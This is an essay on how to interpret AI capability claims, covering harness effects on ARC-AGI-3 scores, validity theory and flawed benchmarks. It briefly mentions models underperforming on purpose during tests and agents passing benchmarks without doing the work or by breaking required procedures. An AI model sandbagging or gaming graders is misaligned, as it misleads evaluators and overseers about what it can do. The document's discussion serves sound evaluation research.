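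I think the test of trying can hide a model's failures in practice. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly but answers at random when the numbers have five digits. Its five-digit answers change whenever the tester rewords the question, so they fail the test of trying and the tester discards them. The remaining answers are all correct, so the model looks like a perfect adder. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this, warning that the evidence weakens as a tester rejects more outputs. Testers can address the problem by publishing the number of rejected answers along with the score.

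They also concede that their test cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that it works badly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input changes the task. In such cases, researchers may have to look inside the model.

An evaluator can still use the account despite these objections. But "it would succeed if it tried" needs a threshold and a published test of whether the model is trying before two testers can be expected to agree on it.

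### Why a failure proves less than a success

On this account, a model has a capability if it displays it under at least one set of conditions. A tester can establish that a model has a capability by finding a single set-up in which it succeeds reliably and for the right reason. Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so a claim that a model lacks a capability always rests on an argument that the search was good enough.

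How much one success proves depends on what else could have produced it. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence, because a guess could also produce it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence about the system that produced it, which includes Alpöge, because there was no existing proof to memorise and guessing could not produce 17 million valid lines of Lean.

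A failed test is evidence that a model cannot do something only to the extent that the testers have ruled out other explanations. They should check that the question has an answer, that the model was allowed a long enough response to give it, and that the scoring software read it correctly. They should also try several prompts and whatever tools the claim allows. A little extra training can help too. Strictly speaking, this produces a new model, but Harding and Sharadin argue that if very little training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even careful testers can mistake unwillingness for inability.

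People can abuse this asymmetry by blaming every failure on the prompt, which makes the claim that a model "can" do something impossible to refute. It is better for the claim to state how much effort was made, such as "two specialists spent a week on prompts and tools, and the model still solved none of the 50 problems". Anyone with the same resources can check that statement, and it remains true if somebody later succeeds with a different method.

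### ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3's games, which come without instructions, show how much the conditions can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, scored 7.8% in July 2026 on the games that ARC Prize keeps for its own evaluations. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the difficulty to memory. Sol reasons privately before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning right after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

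OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's private reasoning and to summarise old material, which is called compaction, instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI defends its settings on the grounds that it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. A harness without them tests the model in a state that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but I think its argument is right for claims about what its products can do.

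Chollet largely agreed. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it tolerable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison is also uneven, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 apparently comes from ARC Prize's own set, where Sol had done worse under the same official harness.

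When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on ARC Prize's own test set with both a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives costs to the nearest $100.

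| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

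Reasoning effort hardly affects scores with the adapter but affects them a great deal with the standard harness, where even the best score is 34 points below the adapter's worst. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but perhaps without private reasoning the model puts more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

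On the games that Astra solved at the same effort level in both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and cost less to run, using about half as many tokens.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the adapter result settles whether Astra can play these games, since one fair set of conditions is enough and the settings contain no information about the games. They would also question whether identical conditions make comparisons between models fair, because the same restriction can hamper one model more than another. Still, someone choosing a model for a system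 that keeps only short notes would want the standard figures.

A comparison that mixes the two harnesses answers neither question. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% in a table and disclosed in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. Many news reports repeated the two scores without the footnote, including one by TNW, which later published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. As that article points out, one like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. This is still a very large improvement. If OpenAI's settings had tripled Sol's score on these games, as they did on the public ones, the other like-for-like comparison might have been roughly 99.9% with 23%.

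The gap between harnesses persisted in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one figure per model without naming the harness, Fable 5.2 has 97.7% and is behind GPT-6.2. Whether GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 is "better at ARC-AGI-3" therefore depends on the harness.

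More elaborate harnesses can raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The model's weights were the same each time. However, when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, so part of the gain comes from the reruns.

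Schema looks like the kind of harness Chollet excludes, because its designers built it around the problem these games pose. Harding and Sharadin suggest that sufficiently complex software around a model should count as part of a new model, and I find that sensible here. The claim that Sol with Schema can play these games is well supported, but the credit belongs partly to the people who decided that the model should write programs and test them.

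Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, also changed the model. Frieder compressed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to run on a single graphics card, and had it record confirmed rules and failed hypotheses in files. The system reached 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder attributes this to many complementary choices, so we can infer little from the score about what the original model could do alone.

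### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Readers could easily have taken Sol's 7.8% to mean that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games. A year earlier, many had drawn a broader negative conclusion from an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be increased steadily. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

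The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they showed what the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less, even though they had token budget left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalised to harder puzzles, and many readers took this to mean that the models could not reason.

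Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author and made two main objections. First, the experiment required the models to write out every move, and the longest solutions would not fit within their output limit of about 64,000 tokens. Even at five tokens a move, a fifteen-disk solution needs more than 160,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the fifteen-disk solution, the models did well. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution. The river-crossing puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models received a zero for failing to solve it.

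The second objection is decisive for those puzzles, but the first explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. Ten disks need about 5,000 tokens at the same rate, which is well within the limit, and the models were already failing at that size. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Asking for a program also changes the task, because a person can know the method and still lose track during a thousand moves.

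Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain their failures. When the river crossings were solvable, the models solved them with more than 100 pairs.

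In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already on sale when Apple's paper appeared. Their harness gave the model the method, prompted it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The result shows that a language model in a suitable harness can carry out more than a million steps without a mistake, but not that the model could plan the solution, since the researchers provided the plan.

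Several models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi in one answer without tools. That narrow claim still holds, but it never implied that language models cannot reason. By November 2026, Claude had helped produce a proof far longer than any of Apple's puzzle solutions, with Lean checking each step.

### Attempts, tools and cost

Apple's researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle. The number of attempts affects how to interpret successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*.

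| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Practically certain | 35% |

A model that solves a problem half the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in ten attempts, but almost certainly not in all ten. "It can solve this" could mean that the model succeeds at least once or that it succeeds every time. The first meaning is appropriate when something can pick out the right answer, as the proof checker Lean does for proofs, or when a single success would do harm. A hospital that acts on the first answer it gets needs a model that comes closer to succeeding every time.

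The same arithmetic limits what failures prove. A model with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Even 25 failures in 25 attempts rule out only success rates above about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The formula applies to a single problem and can mislead when applied to an average. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. Sol probably solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts add little. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, which suggests there were few tasks it could never solve.

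Testers can also get extra chances by varying the conditions. OpenAI's announcement reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, so it gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. Searching for the best conditions is legitimate elicitation when the question is what a model can do at all. It is misleading when one model gets a longer search than its rivals, or when customers can't buy the best-scoring set-up. For example, TNW reports that one of the scores OpenAI revised after the launch came from a reasoning level that Sol does not offer commercially.

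Tools change the claim in a similar way. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model built a route-finder, added rules for combat and then modelled the moving patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Finally, a claim that a model can do something often suggests that it is worth using for it. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per 90-minute session (about $13 per game attempted), plus $5 per game completed. Astra's cheapest run in the table cost about $17,300, or about $315 per game if it covered all 55 games in ARC Prize's own set.

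## How does a score become evidence of a capability?

Even after testers fix the model, the harness, the number of attempts and the budget, a test gives them only a score. They still need an argument to get from "95% on these questions" to "this model reasons mathematically". Psychologists have worked on such arguments for a century, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Validity theory is their name for the study of when these arguments succeed.

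### Defining an ability by its test

The quickest way to close the gap between a score and an ability is to define the ability as whatever the test measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring did this in 1923, writing in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a general version, now known as operationalism, in which a scientific concept means only the operations used to measure it. On this view, an astronomer who measures a distance with light is strictly using a different concept from someone who measures a length with a ruler.

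An operationalist could define "GSM8K ability" as the ability to answer the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The claim that a model has this ability would be precise, but it would support no prediction about problems outside the benchmark. Anyone who expects the model to solve those too is relying on a broader idea of arithmetical ability, which the definition was supposed to replace. The definition would also make it impossible to improve the test, because a different test would define a different ability.

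Boring knew the definition was narrow and offered it as a starting point, which psychologists could extend as they found out what else went with high scores. He also thought psychologists had done damage by using familiar words for what they measured. When US Army psychologists put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, people exclaimed that they lived in a nation of fourteen-year-olds. But the tests covered only one part of the mind, and some competent army surgeons had scored low.

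### Networks of expected results

Cronbach and Meehl explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) why psychologists usually want more than an operational definition. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the hours since its last meal, but a theorist interested in the body's need for food will reject this definition, because the need also depends on how much energy the animal has used.

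Psychologists already had ways of checking some tests. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but will use a block test if it has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts job performance. A spelling test has content validity if its words are a fair sample of the words pupils were supposed to learn. Neither check is enough for a trait such as anxiety, because there is no single outcome that a perfect anxiety test would forecast and no agreed list of situations to sample.

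For such traits, Cronbach and Meehl proposed a nomological network, a stated set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable results. In their imaginary example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' career aims or values. A theory of anxiety can explain this whole pattern, but if the test measured ambition, its scores should have correlated with career aims.

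A network for mathematical reasoning might make three predictions, any of which could fail: models with high GSM8K scores also do well at algebra and logic, a model's score stays the same when someone changes the names in the problems, and the score has little to do with how well the model writes limericks.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that this approach suits language models best. Researchers don't have to establish that reasoning exists as a thing inside the model, but they must say what they mean by the word. They can also give one model far more tests than any human volunteer would complete.

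Writing the network down can also show why people disagree. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. People who argue over whether language models reason often mean different things by "reason" in the same way.

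The main objection is that a loose network fits too many things. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), who doubted in *The Concept of Validity* that, for almost any psychological term, such relations could pick it out unambiguously. This is a serious problem for language models because a larger model with more training tends to do better at algebra, logic and limericks. The positive correlations in the network might therefore reflect only size and training. A predicted absence of correlation is more informative but harder to find.

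Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks were too simple, and that cheap testing will allow richer ones. That may be right, but psychology's record is discouraging. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### Arguments about what a score means

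In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test. For example, the same GSM8K result could be good evidence that a model solves short word problems but poor evidence that it reasons.

Messick describes two ways the interpretation of a score can go wrong. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, or something irrelevant may affect the scores. A chemistry exam written in difficult prose underrates people who know the chemistry but read poorly. A sight-reading test overrates a musician who has already practised the piece, and a model that saw the GSM8K questions in training has the same advantage.

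Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a method. The tester writes out every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, then looks for evidence about them, giving most attention to the doubtful ones. Kane feared that people would otherwise collect whatever evidence was easiest to get and leave the doubtful assumptions untested.

This way of thinking now dominates educational testing. In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) quotes the joint standards of three American professional associations, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

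The main advantage of this method for language models is that modest claims need only modest evidence. A firm that wants a model to sort its invoices needs evidence that the model can sort them, but doesn't need a theory of reasoning. The drawback, as Freiesleben points out, is that the method doesn't explain what reasoning is. Two testers could write equally careful arguments about "reasoning" and mean different things by it. According to Freiesleben, Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically also need a nomological network.

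Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which critics think makes the concept too broad. If a company dismisses its bookkeepers because of a benchmark result, the dismissals matter a great deal, but they don't show whether the model can add.

### Ability as a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler and stricter definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

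Requiring a causal link rules out some misleading correlations. Suppose models' scores on a quiz about capital cities rise and fall exactly with their GSM8K scores, because larger models do better at both. The quiz still wouldn't measure arithmetic, because improving only a model's arithmetic wouldn't change its quiz answers. Borsboom and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study how an attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

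Language models are well suited to this in one respect, because researchers can alter their internal parts and see how the answers change. If disabling a component that adds numbers lowered a model's GSM8K score but not its reading scores, that would be strong evidence that the GSM8K score depends on addition. But Freiesleben notes that such research has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, including the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. It has found nothing as clear for reasoning in general. Anyone who holds strictly to the causal definition would have to suspend judgement for now on whether any benchmark measures reasoning in a language model.

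The definition also sets no minimum for the effect's size. If reasoning affected the scores slightly and reading ability affected them a lot, the test would still count as a valid test of reasoning, though a buyer would learn little about reasoning from it.

The theories are easier to combine than their supporters' disputes suggest. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) use the causal definition to explain what validity is and Kane's method to find out whether a test has it. Networks can then give words such as "reasoning" their meaning. It makes sense to start with Kane's list of inferences, because it shows whether a claim needs a theory of reasoning at all.

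### From GSM8K to "reasons mathematically"

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the approach as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference. The symbol ∧ means "and". If the scores are as reported and the assumptions are true, the inference follows.

If an assumption is false, the conclusion is unsupported but could still be true. It is also easy to satisfy the formula by assuming too much, for example that every model scoring above 90% on GSM8K reasons mathematically. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence for A. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt a four-step procedure from educational testing: define the inference, specify its conditions, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to fit that evidence.

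Suppose a model correctly answers 1,253 (95%) of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, and its developer announces that it "reasons mathematically". When asked what this means, the developer says that the model can solve unfamiliar mathematical problems by valid steps. Drawing that conclusion from the score requires several smaller inferences, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | Conditions | Evidence to look for |
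|---|---|---|
| From this score to new questions of the same kind | The model had not seen the questions; they are independent draws from one source; there are enough of them | A search of the training data; results on newly written questions; a margin of error |
| From GSM8K to other mathematics tests | Performance holds up with other topics, wording, numbers and scoring rules | Results on several other tests |
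| From the tests to mathematical problem-solving | The tests cover the essential parts of it; the scoring rewards real success | The judgement of mathematicians and teachers |
| From solving problems to reasoning | A plausible theory says what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities; the tests sample what the theory describes | Checks of the theory's predictions; study of how the model reaches its answers |

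The third step is to gather the evidence, which here has clear weaknesses. The GSM8K questions have been public since 2021, so a newer model may well have trained on them. They also cover only a small part of mathematics and include no proofs, and exact-match scoring ignores the steps leading to the answer.

Evidence often supports only part of a claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers collected new photographs by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image tests gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can show which models are better at classifying images, but not how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

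The fourth step is to narrow the claim. If the developer can show that the GSM8K questions were new to the model, the score supports the claim that this version will answer about 95% of new questions written in the same way. If the model also beats a rival on several other school tests, the developer can add that it is better than the rival at school mathematics. The developer needs evidence on the last two rows of the table before claiming that the model "reasons mathematically". Freiesleben thinks researchers who test language models have largely ignored standards of this kind.

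A school that wants to use the model as a tutor needs more evidence, even if the narrow claim is true. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask whether a decision based on the score serves its purpose, is fair to different groups and avoids harmful side effects. A model might solve nearly every problem and still explain badly, help fluent readers more than others, or leave pupils with less practice.

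### The margin of error

Only the first row of the table has well-established mathematics behind it. If its three conditions hold, the measured score will be close to the score that the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 95% on 1,319 questions, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,319), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a range of 93.8% to 96.2%. If testers repeated this with many fresh sets of questions and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true rate. With 100 questions the margin would be 4.3 points. Halving any margin takes four times as many questions.

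A claim needs this margin only if it extends to questions outside GSM8K, because a tester can ask the model every question in the test. If the claim covers just those questions, the score can vary only because the model may answer differently on another run.

The formula also assumes that the results on different questions are independent. Suppose testers make 1,320 questions by writing ten versions of each of 132 problems, and the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong. They then have only 132 independent results, so the margin grows from 1.2 points to 3.7.

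Comparing models needs a different calculation. Suppose a second model answers 1,240 of the same 1,319 questions correctly, one percentage point below the first. Judging whether the lead is real requires knowing how often exactly one of the models was right. The overlap between the two scores' margins of error doesn't settle that question.

| Only the first model right | Only the rival right | Lead | 95% margin on the lead |
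|---|---|---|---|
| 23 questions | 10 questions | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |
| 63 questions | 50 questions | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

The lead is probably real in the first case, but it could easily be luck in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the testers publish results for each question.

Small leads can decide who wins a competition. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, teams submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers drew new test sets at random from the evaluation data, a different model won at predicting school grades more than half the time.

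These margins reflect only the chance variation in which questions ended up in the test. If a model has memorised the answers, adding more questions from the same leaked source will shrink the margin but leave the score just as misleading.

### Do theories of human ability apply to models?

Testers need a theory of reasoning to make the inference in the last row of the table, from solving problems to reasoning. Psychologists have such a theory for people, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for their definition of AGI. Freiesleben describes its three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory. The top level is a general factor, which represents the tendency of people who do well in one area to do well in others.

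Freiesleben recommends this theory as a first network for language models. A reasoning score would be a weighted average of results on sequences, logical syllogisms, planning and similar tasks. Models with high reasoning scores should also have good working memory, but their reasoning scores should be unrelated to their emotional intelligence. The argument for borrowing a human theory is that people who hear that a model "reasons" will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well. A test based on the human network checks whether those expectations are justified.

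However, the theory summarises how people differ, so it covers little of what nearly all of them share. Mathematics examiners don't check whether a student can remember what happened that morning, because nearly every student can. It would be worth checking in a model, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Freiesleben also cites studies suggesting that some models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory.

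A mismatch like this shows that something is wrong, but not what. The reasoning tests may be measuring something else, or the link between reasoning and working memory may not exist in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are still learning how to design them. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but testers who always blamed the benchmark could never discover that the human theory doesn't fit language models. Cronbach and Meehl argued that nobody can keep defending a claim about a test against repeated negative results. If different teams with well-made tests kept finding strong reasoning alongside weak working memory, researchers would have to drop the link for models and admit that "reasoning" means something different when applied to them.

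The evidence for a network is also harder to collect from models than from people. Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up separately, but many language models share training data, methods or a parent model, so ten models from one company may provide little more evidence than one. A correlation that holds among this year's models might also disappear when developers change how they train the next ones.

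Testers can't avoid these problems by giving a model an established intelligence test. Freiesleben warns that the test's questions may be in the training data, and Freiesleben and Zezulka advise against simply applying human tests to language models. A psychologist can infer much about a person from a high score on a reasoning test because earlier studies measured what else people with high scores can do. Researchers would have to repeat those studies with language models before they could infer as much from a model's score.

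## How well do published benchmarks define what they measure?

Benchmark builders could follow Kane's advice and write out every step from the score to the conclusion. In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest audit so far of how often builders of language-model benchmarks do something similar. Most builders defined the ability they wanted to test, but only about half gave evidence that their benchmark measured it.

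### An audit of 445 papers

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark. Experts, 29 in all, read the remaining 522 papers and discarded 77. For each of the other 445, one expert answered a list of questions about the definition, tasks, scoring and claims, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

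To check the ratings, pairs of reviewers independently rated 46 of the papers.

| Finding | Share of papers | How often two reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the construct | 78.2% | 54% |
| Definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 49% |
| Offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 54% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 80% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |

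A definition is contested if experts dispute it, as they do with "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers gave a definition that the reviewers considered widely agreed. A paper that uses a contested definition can still make a testable claim if it says which meaning it has chosen, but claims are harder to test when a paper gives no definition at all.

Across all the questions, the reviewers agreed 68% of the time. Bean and colleagues convert agreement into a kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from picking answers at random and 1 is perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.524, which is moderate, but it was only 0.07 on whether a paper defines its construct at all. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), more often than the experts did on this question. Few papers were rated twice, so the low agreement may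 be partly bad luck. But the experts also seem to have had different ideas of what counts as a definition, so the 78.2% figure is much less certain than it looks.

The raters agreed 93% of the time on whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. The answer was yes for 435 papers and no for 18. A paper with a very broad definition passes this check easily, but the result suggests that much of the exaggeration about benchmarks happens in announcements and news reports rather than in the papers.

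The audit rates what authors wrote, and a test can be good even if its paper never argues for it. It counts each paper once, however many laboratories use the benchmark. It omits tests that companies release without peer review and all benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, including most of those behind the claims about GPT-6 Astra. The figures support the conclusion that many authors haven't shown that their benchmarks measure what matters. This is weaker than the statement by Bean and colleagues, in a public summary, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

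### Words and examples

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticised AI benchmarks. They found the studies by starting with well-known critiques and following citations in both directions. They grouped the criticisms under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. One study found that four fairness benchmarks left the meaning of words such as "stereotype" unspecified. Another found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results. Because the review searched only for papers about faults, it is useful for identifying possible problems but can't show how common they are.

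*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper on construct validity by Deborah Raji and colleagues, calls it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to present a dataset as a test of general ability. Raji's coauthors included Hanna and Bender, the critics of the term "AGI". The title alludes to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

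Part of the reason is that nobody has a list of everything a generally able system should be able to do, so the designers of a "general" benchmark can't draw a fair sample of tasks the way a pollster draws one from a list of voters. They have to choose the tasks themselves, and they tend to choose what interests them or is easy to score. Adding more subjects makes the test broader, but the designers still have no complete list to sample from. A claim with clear limits, such as one about school arithmetic in English, doesn't have this problem.

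The computational linguist David Schlangen distinguishes between describing a task in words and defining it only through examples. "Repair the reported fault without breaking anything else" is a description. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 examples of faults from real software projects, each with automatic tests that a repair must pass. People state capability claims in words, but the score comes from the examples, which can require something different. In one problem, a model can do everything described and still fail. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tests also require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions.

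### Faulty graders

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

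In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete work.

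Lenient grading is a common fault in benchmarks for agents, AI systems that use tools to work through many steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound benchmark. A system should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and the grader should report success if and only if the system completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws under the first condition and seven under the second.

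Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench include impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. A program that always returned an empty reply passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

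A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The rule accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so rerunning the test would not reveal the mistake.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated auditor found ways to pass nearly all the tasks in nine out of ten agent benchmarks without doing the work. This shows what a cheating system could score, not that published scores came from cheating. Graders that check only the final result can also pass agents that broke the required procedure. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas found such violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

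### Saturation

A benchmark with a perfect grader can still stop being informative once the best models all do about equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are close to the highest score anyone has reached and chance could explain the differences between them. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

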